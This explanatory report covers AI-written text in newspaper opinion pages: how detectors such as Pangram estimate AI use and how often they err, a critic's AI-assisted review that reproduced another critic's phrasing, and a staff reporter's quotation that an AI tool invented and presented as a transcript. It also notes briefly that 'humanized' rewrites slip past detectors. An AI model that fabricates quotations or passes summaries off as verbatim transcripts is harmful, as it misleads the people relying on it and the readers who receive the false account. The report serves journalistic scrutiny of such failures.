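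Livingstone wrote the day after The Atlantic's article, before Gilgan had described her questions to the chatbots. One of those questions supports Gilgan, because asking whether she was putting all the blame on her ex-husband is the kind of self-questioning that Livingstone wants from a memoirist. But Gilgan also said that she used AI to stay "rational and unemotional about a really emotional topic", and Livingstone had complained that the essay lacked emotion.

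## How AI writing is detected, and how much was found in opinion pages

AI detectors mostly work in one of two ways. Some use a language model to calculate how predictable each word in a text is. Chatbots favor likely words, so a text with few unlikely ones looks like AI output. This method can mistake human writing for AI output because many people also write predictably, especially in academic English or in a second language.

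Pangram, which gave the highest estimate for Gilgan's essay, uses a neural network that its developers trained to distinguish human writing from AI writing by showing it many examples of both. Its developers don't write rules about features such as dashes or groups of three, so nobody can look up why it classified a text as it did. Pangram highlights phrases that it associates with AI, but a person could have written any of them. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that plagiarism checkers, unlike AI detectors, can cite evidence that other people can check.

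According to Pangram (2026), version 3.1 of its detector needs at least 75 words. It splits a text into windows and labels each one as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. Each window also gets a score between 0 and 1. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, on a software company's blog, gives the formula for a later version as the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. Under that formula, a score of 0.5 can mean a 100% probability that the text is AI-assisted, or a 50% probability that it is fully AI-generated and a 50% probability that it is fully human-written.

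### What "mixed" leaves open

The older Pangram 2, which supplied the data for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), gave each article a single label of human-written, AI-generated or mixed. They explain that "mixed" means only that the program classified some parts of an article as human-written and other parts as AI-generated. The label could fit an op-ed that a chatbot drafted before the writer rewrote half of it, or one that the writer drafted herself before having a chatbot smooth the weaker half.

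Quotations can also produce a mixed label. If a chatbot drafts a news story around a real interview, the quotations are still human. Among flagged articles with at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76 percent had at least one such quotation that Pangram judged human-written. A writer may also have quoted a chatbot, which could explain the mixed label on one Times essay, "I'm a Therapist. ChatGPT Is Eerily Effective".

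Some mixed labels reflect errors or uncertainty. Pangram has acknowledged that an earlier version sometimes labeled AI-generated documents of over 2,000 words as mixed because it misclassified the later parts as human writing. Russell and colleagues also counted Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" verdicts as mixed, so the category includes articles that the program couldn't classify with confidence.

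The newer labels are supposed to separate AI drafting from AI editing. Spero (2025), in *Introducing Pangram 3.0 with AI assistance detection*, wrote that many users wanted to know whether someone had used AI "to smooth their own words" or to generate a whole essay. Telling the two apart is hard. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the originals but flagged 64 percent after an AI tool lightly edited them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80 percent of the lightly edited versions. The paper treats these flags as potential false positives because a person supplied the source text. The Times would treat them as correct because its freelancer policy forbids that kind of editing.

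AI editing is hard to detect partly because it leaves no consistent stylistic pattern, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). It does leave some traces, and the word "notably" appeared about 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates an overall score for AI editing by multiplying how much of a text the AI changed by how heavily it changed those parts. This score can't distinguish between different kinds of editing, because rewriting a fifth of an essay almost completely can give the same result as making small changes throughout.

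The Times forbids both drafting and editing with generative AI, but the difference still matters a great deal to an editor deciding whether to trust a writer again.

### False positive rates

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI. Pangram has published several figures for its own detector. Its 2024 *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* gave 0.19 percent. Russell and colleagues cite a company figure of 0.001 percent for news articles, and eesel AI reports 0.0041 percent for Pangram 4 on a million samples of English web text. The company measured these rates on different versions of the detector and different kinds of writing, so they don't establish the rate for op-eds.

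Outsiders can check such claims by running the detector on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tried Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It flagged two, even with mixed labels counted as flags. A smaller open model from the same company flagged 1,593 of the same pages, so the error rate depends heavily on which version is used. Pangram gave the team free credits but did not direct the research.

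Other tests also favor Pangram, the commercial product. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, reports that Pangram had error rates near zero, while open-source detection misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. Russell and colleagues give Pangram's false positive rate in that research as 0.08 percent. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts. That test is weak because a detector that wrongly flags one text in a hundred would still flag none of the 200 about 13 percent of the time.

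*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) gives more cause for concern about false positives. It reports results from running Pangram 3.1 on essays submitted to a public policy master's program from 2020 to 2022. Pangram labeled no more than 0.1 percent of them AI, but counting mixed labels as well raised the rate to between 1.4 and 2.8 percent, depending on the year. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags might be correct, but there were already false positives in 2020.

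These were personal essays of roughly 250 to 500 words, so they resemble "Modern Love" submissions more than web pages do. Each applicant submitted several, and in each of those years between 6 and 12 percent of applicants had at least one essay that Pangram labeled AI or mixed. For a freelancer who files every week, the risk of getting at least one such label also grows with each piece.

### Writers whose first language isn't English

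The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which also appears in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the test essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

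*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent. Pangram was not among the 13, but the effect of editing is relevant to published essays such as Gilgan's, which an editor has already changed.

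The commercial detectors seem to do better. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores, although their main analysis used GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram. Pangram says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native writing, though it noticed a slight increase for human writing put through Google Translate. The 2023 result can't be assumed to apply to Pangram, but someone who drafts in Spanish and translates the draft with software still has reason to worry.

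### The audit of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues released their audit in October 2025 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists four of the eight authors as affiliated with Pangram, including Spero and the company's co-founder Bradley Emi. These four have a commercial interest in readers trusting the detector, but the team published its analysis code and links to the articles, so others can repeat the work.

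The news part covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2 percent AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed. The combined rate was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. The researchers also checked facts by hand in 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones.

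The opinion part covers 44,803 pieces that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025. The table gives the share that Pangram labeled AI-generated or mixed. "Summer" runs from 1 June to 15 September.

| Paper | Opinion, 2022 | Opinion, 2025 | Opinion, summer 2025 | News, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.94% | 1.80% |
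| Washington Post | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 0.1% | 3.4% | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3.4% | 4.56% | 0.71% |

The finding that drew most attention was that opinion pieces across the three papers were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain detected AI text. At the Times they were only 1.6 times as likely, because it had both the lowest opinion rate of the three and the highest news rate. The 6.4 figure mostly reflects the Post and the Journal. The combined news rate of 0.71 percent is so close to the rates at those two papers that Times articles can't have made up more than about a seventh of the news sample.

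Guests wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Pangram found AI use by 219 writers, most of them occasional contributors, and the rates were highest among political figures, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5 percent. Russell and colleagues suggest that guests generally lack the editorial routines and newsroom support that staff have. The university's announcement mistakenly gave 219 as the number of articles, which is about half the true figure.

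Newspapers almost never disclose AI use to readers. Of 200 flagged news articles the researchers checked, each from a different newspaper, seven disclosed it. The researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. The sample did not include opinion pieces, but they describe AI use in those as "almost completely undisclosed" too.

### How many of the flags were wrong

Pangram flagged about 430 of the 44,803 opinion pieces, or 0.96 percent. If people had written all 44,803 without AI, the expected number of false alarms would be that total multiplied by the false positive rate. The last column shows the same calculation for the 5,029 pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot.

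| Assumed false positive rate | False alarms in 44,803 pieces | False alarms in the 5,029 early pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 5 |
| 1% | 448 | 50 |

Pangram flagged 5 of the early pieces, which fits a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, false alarms alone could explain all 430 flags, but that rate is far too high, because it would have produced about 50 flags among the early pieces. The company's figure of 0.001 percent looks too low, because at that rate even one false alarm among the early pieces would have been unlikely.

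On that estimate, about 45 of the 430 flags were wrong, or roughly one in ten. The estimate rests on only five events, and the researchers' 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.23 percent, which would mean between 18 and 103 false alarms. Even at the high end, more than 300 of the flagged pieces would contain AI text.

A flag also becomes more likely to be correct as AI use spreads, because there is more AI writing to find. Pangram flagged 267 of 7,932 opinion pieces from 2025. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, only about 8 of those flags, or 3 percent, would be wrong. This calculation assumes the detector is no more accurate than it was in 2022, when probably all its flags were wrong.

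The estimate assumes that people in 2025 still wrote much as they did in 2022. If people have picked up phrases from chatbots but still write without them, the false positive rate will have risen. The true number of AI-assisted pieces could also be higher than the number flagged, because detector makers accept more misses to avoid accusing innocent people. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites that had been "humanized", or reworded to pass as human writing.

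Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero, but the result is less reassuring than they suggest. Of 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled AI, GPTZero labeled 108 human-written. The researchers' suggestion that the two programs treat mixed text differently doesn't explain much, because none of the 500 had a mixed label from Pangram and the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed labels as AI. GPTZero was probably wrong about most of the 108. If Pangram's false positive rate on news was also near 0.1 percent, only about 1 percent of its AI labels there would be wrong, far less than the roughly one-fifth that GPTZero contradicted.

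### Semafor's count after the reminder

In August 2026, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported on 310 guest articles the same three papers had published over the previous month. Pangram labeled 10 of them AI, meaning at least 80 percent of the text looked AI-generated, and found some AI text in another 40. A Pangram spokesperson told Semafor that its false positive rate was 0.01 percent. Even at the much higher rates Isley and colleagues found when they counted mixed labels, only 4 to 9 of the 50 flags would be false alarms.

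Twelve of the 50 articles were in the Times. Pangram labeled 11 of them partly AI-written and one AI. The one labeled AI was a 2 August essay by Jen Easterly, who ran the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency under President Biden. Easterly didn't respond to Semafor, and a Times spokesperson didn't comment on the finding about her essay. Albergotti quoted the Times's ban on using AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", which on its face addresses editing less than the freelancer policy does.

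The Post had published 17 of the flagged articles and the Journal the other 21. One Post column, by Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell, was about AI cheating at universities. Pangram scored it 100 percent AI. Schnell said the thinking was his own, he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar, and the Post had then edited the piece several times. Schnell, who is from Venezuela, also mentioned the evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The Post declined to discuss the flagged articles and pointed to its policy, which requires guests to confirm that they did not create or manipulate their submissions with AI. The use of ChatGPT that Schnell described seems to break that policy, even if his account is complete. The score can't show whether it is complete, because Pangram often flags light editing.

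The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, whose Journal op-ed also scored 100 percent, readily confirmed that he had used AI to write it.

None of this measures whether the reminder worked. Albergotti had no count from before May to compare with, and he didn't say how many of the 310 articles were in the Times, so the paper's own rate is unknown. The 2.94 percent from summer 2025 isn't a usable baseline because it includes staff columnists and comes from an older version of Pangram. Many of the writers may also never have received the email, since a former official who contributes one essay in August, for example, might not have been on the list in May.

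Albergotti was surprised to find so little AI writing. He guessed that chatbots' poor prose and "a slight fear of embarrassment" had kept the number down. If so, that spring's scandals could have discouraged Times contributors as much as the email did. The count shows at most that some AI-assisted guest essays probably still got into the Times after the reminder.

### When one freelancer is accused

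Suppose an editor receives 1,000 freelance essays and the writers of 30 used AI, a share close to the one Pangram found in opinion pieces in 2025. If Pangram catches all 30 and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of the others as AI, she will suspect about one innocent writer. If she also acts on mixed labels, and the false positive rates from the admissions essays apply, she will suspect between 14 and 27 innocent writers, or about a third to a half of everyone she suspects. The false positive rate for op-eds in 2022 was much lower even with mixed labels, perhaps because op-eds are longer or because the researchers used another version of Pangram. The editor can't know in advance which rate applies to a given essay.

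How the essay came to attention also matters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, someone who ran all 11,862 Times opinion pieces in the audit through Pangram would get about 12 false alarms, and could post each one online claiming a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that the writer Derek Thompson, who had interviewed Pangram's founder, fears "AI-writing witch hunts".

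A flag is a good reason to ask the writer questions and look for better evidence. The editor can test the draft as submitted, which rules out changes by the paper's staff. She can also compare it with the writer's work from before 2022 and ask for notes and earlier versions. A second detector helps if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives from Pangram's open model and from a detector based on predictability were independent, so the two rarely flagged the same human-written page. Two Pangram products, however, tended to miss the same AI texts.

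Human judgment is a poor substitute for detection software. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate essays for signs of AI, the officers rated an AI essay higher than a human one only about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even that figure assumes GPTZero labeled the essays correctly.

The publicly known cases mostly depended on what the writers said. Gilgan, Schnell and Druckenmiller all described using AI when asked. A denial makes a case much harder to resolve. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues wrote that nobody had reached a conclusive determination.

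A detector's flag alone is not enough reason for the Times to stop commissioning a freelancer, and certainly not enough to name her publicly. If she denies using AI and her drafts support her, the editor should trust the drafts over the flag.

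## The book review that repeated another critic's words

*Watching Over Her*, a novel by the French writer Jean-Baptiste Andrea, follows the life of a sculptor in twentieth-century Italy. Christobel Kent reviewed it for *The Guardian* in August 2025. The American edition came out on 6 January 2026, and the Times published Alex Preston's review the same day. Preston is an experienced British novelist and critic who had also written for *The Guardian*.

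Late in March, a reader told the Times that the two reviews were similar. The paper investigated, and Preston admitted using AI. On 30 March, the Times added an editors' note to his review with a link to Kent's, and emailed *The Guardian* about the overlap. A spokesperson told TheWrap that Preston would no longer write for the paper. Critics later contrasted this penalty with the paper's treatment of a staff reporter. Preston said he hadn't used AI in his five other Times reviews, and the editors wrote in the note that they had "found no issues in those pieces" (Landymore, *NYT Cuts Ties With Writer as Scrutiny of AI Content Grows*).

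### What matched

*The Guardian* compared the two reviews in a report republished by Graphic Online as *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI*, and Landymore quoted a longer passage. Three of the paired passages are below.

| Kent in *The Guardian* | Preston in the Times |
|---|---|
| "rich in smaller characters" | "rich in secondary characters" |
| "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" | "lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" |
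| "a song of love to a country of contradictions" | "a love song to a country of contradictions" |

The order of these similarities is much harder to explain as coincidence than any one of them alone. Plenty of people have called Italy contradictory, but after "contradictions", Kent describes the country with five adjectives, and four of them follow in the same order in Preston's review. Both reviews then describe Italian life as performance and end the passage with circuses on wasteland.

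Kavanagh (2026), in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, says that Preston's review draws "full paragraphs" from Kent's. The published comparisons show only two reworked passages, one about the minor characters and one that sums up the novel. But the second is Kent's verdict on the book, so Preston's review presented her judgment as his.

### How the tool could have produced Kent's words

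A language model can store pieces of its training text and later reproduce them, which researchers call memorization. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. They gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks, including reviews of 250 books, and searched a large collection of web pages for strings of at least 50 characters from the output. On average, 8 to 15 percent of the output consisted of matching strings.

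Many of those strings were stock phrases that anyone might write. Memorization also contributed, because the overlap was almost twice as high in news articles about events before the models' training ended as in articles about later events. Telling the models to avoid existing text reduced the average overlap, but they still occasionally copied 600 or 700 characters in a row. These were 2024 models, so the rates may be different now.

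None of the published matches between Preston and Kent reaches 50 identical characters, so this test would have missed all of them. They are also too short to prove memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives about 37 matching words in a row as the usual minimum for that, and the longest published match here is seven, ignoring punctuation. A seven-word match can be good evidence of copying when the surrounding sentences match too, but it doesn't show where the program got the words.

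The other possibility is that the tool searched the web. A chatbot with search turns the user's request into a query, downloads some of the results and adds their text to the model's input, alongside the user's draft. The model can then copy that text without having memorized it. Cooper makes the same point with the example of a chatbot that is given the first line of a Harry Potter book and told to repeat it. Repeating the line shows only that the chatbot can follow the instruction.

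The Times itself objected to this kind of copying when it sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025. It alleged that products like Perplexity's often give users "verbatim or near-verbatim" copies of what they retrieve. One example was a Wirecutter product review, "The Best Slippers", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025).

Web search is the more likely explanation for Preston's review. Kent's article was only a few months old, and developers usually stop collecting training text well before they release a model, so many of the chatbots available to him had probably never been trained on it. Models also memorize a text more readily when it appears many times in their training data. The *Watching Over Her* pages of Simon & Schuster and the bookseller Tertulia both quote Kent's line about the country of contradictions as praise for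 the book, but neither includes her sentence about Stefano. A tool that had found only this publicity could not have copied that sentence, so it must have had the review itself or a fuller copy.

The copying was probably more obvious because the book was new. In *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*, Leith suspects that Kent's lines came through "nearly undigested" because the tool had so few other reviews to blend them with. Tertulia counts only three reviews by critics, and one may be Preston's. A commenter under Leith's post added that a chatbot can't read a new novel, so if someone asks it to extend a review, it has to get its opinions from other critics.

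All of this is still inference. The Decoder stated as fact that the tool accessed the internet, but its evidence was how similar the sentences were. A writer in UnHerd, a British opinion site, said the tool was ChatGPT, though neither Preston nor the Times named it in their public statements. Preston may have pasted Kent's review, or notes from it, into the tool along with his draft. His chat history would probably show what happened, but nobody has published it.

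He may have had no warning about the source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that three of six chatbots gave no source in roughly one in seven answers about the news, even though the researchers had told them to cite sources. Someone who asks for help with a draft is less likely to request them.

### "Expand and smooth it"

The Times and Preston described his use of AI differently. The Times said he had used a tool "to assist him in producing the piece", which sounds like help with the writing. Preston said he had misused an editing tool on his own draft, which suggests he used it after the writing.

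His fullest account, which he sent to Leith, makes the two versions fairly easy to reconcile. The draft was "under length" and he was "rushing badly", so he asked the tool to "expand and smooth it" and to apply American spelling and the Times's house style. Smoothing is editing, but a tool can't expand a short review without writing some of it. Preston maintained that the review was his "in the vast majority of its substance", which may be true. The Times version identifies Vittorio as the sculptor's childhood friend and fellow craftsman, which Kent's matching sentence doesn't do. That small detail is consistent with Preston's claim, but his original draft would be much better evidence.

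Leith believes Preston, but he is a friendly acquaintance of Preston's and has commissioned work from him. Leith briefly wondered whether AI was a cover story for ordinary plagiarism, then decided that no sane critic would expect to get away with copying *The Guardian* in the *Times*.

Another writer in *UnHerd* finds Preston's account hard to accept. Preston told Leith that he had looked at how the tool "tidied up the end of the review" and hadn't realized that it had also added Kent's language. The writer takes this to mean that Preston checked only part of the text, but thinks it more likely that he read everything and knew that some sentences weren't his, but didn't know they were Kent's.

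The published matches support this suspicion. *The Guardian* described the "country of contradictions" passage as the review's concluding assessment, so some of Kent's most recognizable words were probably in the part Preston says he looked at. He could have read them without recognizing them as Kent's, but only if he mistook them for his own or accepted them as the tool's. Since he had asked the tool to expand the review, he must have expected some new sentences. In his public apology, he admitted using the tool on his draft and missing another critic's language, but he didn't mention whether the tool had written other sentences in the review.

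The freelancer policy prohibits what he did under both his account and the Times's. Its ban on output covers both the expansion and the smoothing. Pasting in the draft breaks the ban on input, so asking only for American spelling would also have been a violation. The policy may be newer than the review, and in the editors' note the Times referred to its "standards" without naming the policy.

### Plagiarism without intent

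In its note, the Times listed two faults: Preston's reliance on AI and his use of another writer's work without credit. The second would have been serious even if he had used no software. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) identifies two victims in most plagiarism: the author who loses credit and the readers who are misled about the source. Kent lost credit and Times readers were misled. The same would have happened if Preston had copied her sentences by hand or had an assistant fill out the draft. His ignorance makes him less dishonest, but he put his name to the review and was responsible for its contents.

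Plagiarism is also broader than copyright infringement, because copyright protects how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself. If the tool had completely reworded Kent's verdict, she might have had no copyright claim, but Preston would still have presented her view of the novel as his own. This matters particularly in a review, because the paper is paying mostly for the critic's opinion.

Kavanagh, who reviews for *The Guardian*, objects that Preston's apology implies everything would have been fine if he had removed the overlapping language. She thinks readers should be able to trust that a review is the critic's own response to the book. The *UnHerd* essay that doubts his account goes further and argues that appropriating "the words of no one in particular" is just as bad as plagiarism.

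That seems too strong. Readers are misled in both cases, but only plagiarism also takes credit from a particular person, such as Kent. Plagiarism is also much easier to prove, because anyone can compare the two reviews. If the AI sentences had looked original, the review might have stayed up indefinitely unless Preston confessed.

### The summer reading list

A freelancer's AI errors had embarrassed newspapers the year before. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list by Marco Buscaglia that they got from King Features, a syndicate that sells ready-made material to newspapers. Ten of the fifteen books didn't exist, but the entries looked plausible because they named real authors. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. Buscaglia admitted that he had used AI and hadn't checked its output, and King Features stopped working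 with him.

In *The 800-Word Book Review*, Neal links Preston's review to the reading list because he thinks short reviews and lists are so formulaic that they're vulnerable to automation. He includes Kent's 767-word review in the criticism, dismissing her string of adjectives for Italy as generic. He may be too hard on Kent, but stock phrasing could help explain why her lines didn't stand out to Preston or his editor. It explains less about the reading list, where the problem was nonexistent books rather than the prose.

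The list's fake titles should have been easy to catch. An editor could have looked up all fifteen titles in a library catalogue or on the publishers' websites in well under an hour. King Features was the best place to check, because that would have protected every newspaper that bought the list. The newspapers could also have checked the titles, or at least a few of them. Ten of the fifteen books were invented, so an editor who picked three at random would have had about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

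The same kind of fact-checking wouldn't have helped with Preston's review, because the novel and Stefano both exist. An editor would have needed to compare the review with other people's writing, for example by running it through plagiarism software or searching for its more unusual phrases. "Lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" would have been a good choice, since search engines generally ignore commas. A search for a whole sentence might have found nothing, because the tool had reworded much of the rest. The novel had so few reviews that an editor could also have read Kent's, which takes about four minutes.

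An AI detector might have flagged the added passages, but it wouldn't have led the editor to Kent. Asking Preston whether he had used AI would have taken less work. He admitted it when the Times confronted him in March, though he might have been less forthcoming in January, before anyone had found the matching sentences. If he had said yes, the editor could have asked for the draft he wrote before using the tool and seen which sentences were new.

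## The invented Poilievre quotation in a staff reporter's article

Two weeks after the Times dropped Preston, one of its staff reporters, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, published a quotation that an AI tool had made up. It appeared in *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada's Liberal Party* (2026), which went online on 14 April and explained how Prime Minister Mark Carney had turned a minority government into a majority. His Liberals had won three special elections on 13 April, and over the previous months he had persuaded five opposition lawmakers, four of them Conservatives, to join his party.

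Stevis-Gridneff's story about defections from the Conservative Party quoted the party's leader, Pierre Poilievre. According to the article, he said in a March speech that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes at the trade publication Press Gazette, reproduces the full passage, which ends with a jab about voters who "sure didn't vote for" a Liberal (Tobitt, 2026).

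On 15 April a reader named Iris replied on Bluesky, a social network, to Stevis-Gridneff's post about the article. Iris had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark in any of them. Pixel Envy noted that the quotation had also run in print, on page A7. The Times corrected the online article on 1 May, 16 days after Iris's reply.

The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that when members of Parliament switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out", and complained of "dirty backroom Liberal deals". The invented quotation wasn't wildly out of character, since both versions would send the defectors back to the voters. But it had him demanding that particular people resign at once, when he had proposed letting constituents petition to remove defectors. It also had him insulting former colleagues in words he hadn't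 used.

The Times's note, in the part that Willison reproduced, says only that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech", meaning the April one. He may have used the word elsewhere, but the quotation would still be fabricated, since the Times has acknowledged that an AI tool composed it.

The San Juan Daily Star ran a version of the article on 16 April that doesn't include the quotation and says only that the defections had drawn complaints of "cynical, self-interested betrayals of voters' preferences".

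### How a summary became a quotation

The Times gave its fullest explanation to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, for Cyca's (2026) article *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's "most recent public remarks". The tool gave her links to a video of a speech and some "purported transcribed quotes" from it. The quotation she published was the tool's summary of his comments, which it had presented as a transcript.

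So she already had the video she needed to check the quotation. She could have found the passage and compared it word for word with the tool's version. That can be tedious on deadline, particularly with a long speech, but if the video had captions, she could have searched them for "turncoats" in seconds. She could also have searched the web for the sentence. If the leader of the opposition had told five lawmakers to resign that night, Canadian reporters would probably have reported it, so finding it nowhere else would have been a warning. An editor could also have asked her when in the video he said it.

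The date was another clue. Stevis-Gridneff had asked for the latest remarks, but the article dated the quotation to March, and Poilievre had given a speech on the subject in April. The tool either missed the April speech or found it and gave the wrong month. Watching the video would probably have exposed this mistake too.

The Times didn't explain why the tool wrote a summary when it was supposed to be transcribing. The tool may have been unable to process the video and worked from other people's descriptions of the speech. In a similar case in May, which Tobitt also lists, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used a tool to summarize expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article. The tool never received the article, and it made up quotations and sources. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs. Nobody outside the Times can test whether the Canadian case had a similar cause,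 because the paper declined to tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used.

The statement's phrase "incorrectly rendered as a transcript" makes the mistake sound like a transcription error, which it wasn't. Transcription software usually fails by getting particular words wrong, such as turning "petition" into "position", and a reporter can correct them by replaying the audio. The invented quotation had no spoken sentence behind it. Cyca, who uses transcription software herself, says journalists know not to trust it verbatim. They use it to find the right part of an interview and then transcribe that part by hand.

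Transcription errors also tend to be easier to notice. A garbled sentence prompts a reporter to check the recording, but the invented Poilievre quotation was fluent, angry and livelier than anything in the passage that replaced it. Cyca calls the real quotation "considerably less swashbuckling". The invented one would have appealed to a reporter who wanted a strong line from the opposition.

Cyca also asked why the correction took so long. A Times spokesperson said that Stevis-Gridneff was not a regular user of Bluesky. This is believable, since plenty of journalists post links on a site and never read the replies. It explains why she missed Iris's question, but not how the paper eventually found out or why its own editing hadn't caught the problem in the meantime. Cyca worries about the quotations that no reader tries to verify. Iris could check this one only because Poilievre's speeches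 are public. Readers can't check an invented line from a private interview, and the person misquoted may not want a fight with the Times.

### Whether the Times was harder on its freelancer

Cyca mainly objects to unequal treatment. The Catch's *NYT's Canada Bureau Chief Used AI for Fake Poilievre Quote* introduces her as an editor at The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, and a contributing writer at The Walrus. She argues that "freelancers are disposable", and that firing one lets a publication look principled without examining how its own newsroom works. Her examples are Preston and Marco Buscaglia, who compiled the summer reading list. A bureau chief has much more influence because other reporters take their standards from her, so Cyca thinks a bureau chief's use of AI is arguably the paper's real policy, regardless of its written policy. She recalls that Jayson Blair left the Times in disgrace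 in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting, and suspects that fabrication no longer ends careers, "at least, not for everyone".

The wording of the two notes supports her. In the note at the top of Preston's review, the Times faulted him for relying on AI at all, calling what he did "a clear violation of The Times's standards". In the note at the bottom of the Poilievre article, it faulted Stevis-Gridneff only for skipping a check, writing that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

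King Features, not the Times, dropped Buscaglia, so his case can't show how the Times treats writers. That leaves a comparison between one freelancer and one staff member.

The comparison is also lopsided, because the public knows what happened to Preston but not whether the Times disciplined Stevis-Gridneff. She told Cyca that she was not at liberty to speak about the incident. The Times had no further comment on the note when CJR asked, and on the day of the email to freelancers, Pugliese wrote that there had been no public update. Employers often keep quiet about disciplining staff, while a newspaper can announce in one sentence that it won't use a freelancer again. Cyca can fairly say that the Times was publicly milder with Stevis-Gridneff than with Preston.

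The two faults were also probably different. If Stevis-Gridneff had checked the quotation against the speech and replaced it with a real one, nothing the tool wrote would have reached readers. If Preston had checked the review just as carefully and removed every phrase of Kent's, a tool would still have written part of it. The Times also lets its staff use some AI tools that it forbids to freelancers, so the search may have been allowed. That isn't certain, because a passage of the paper's AI policy that Cyca quotes says that any newsroom use "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", and a search for remarks the reporter hasn't yet seen begins with a question.

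Stevis-Gridneff's error was worse for readers than Preston's. His plagiarism was unfair to Kent, but nobody has reported that his review gave readers a false fact. Her article gave them a false account of what the leader of the opposition had said. Checking quotations is also one of a reporter's most basic duties. The different rules can justify letting her search with AI, but not such a mild note about what she did with the result.

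The comparison with Blair goes too far. He knowingly and regularly invented material, whereas the Times describes a single remark that its reporter mistook for genuine. Cyca wants publications to treat irresponsible use of AI as seriously as any other fabrication. That makes sense for the correction, because readers are equally misinformed in both cases. But whether the reporter lied surely matters when an editor decides what to do about her.

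Neither of Cyca's examples is a freelancer who published the same kind of quotation in the Times, which would be a fairer test. Other publishers have punished staff and even a former executive for such quotations. Berlingske suspended its journalist. Mediahuis, a European newspaper group, suspended Peter Vandermeersch, the former head of its Irish business, from a fellowship after a reporter found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 blog posts. Vandermeersch had used chatbots to summarize reports and then worked from the summaries. His case was worse than Stevis-Gridneff's, because by his own account he had noticed the problem in two articles months earlier and hadn't corrected them. So Cyca's suspicion that only the powerless are punished for AI errors doesn't hold across the industry, though it could still be right about the Times.

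### The dismissal at Ars Technica

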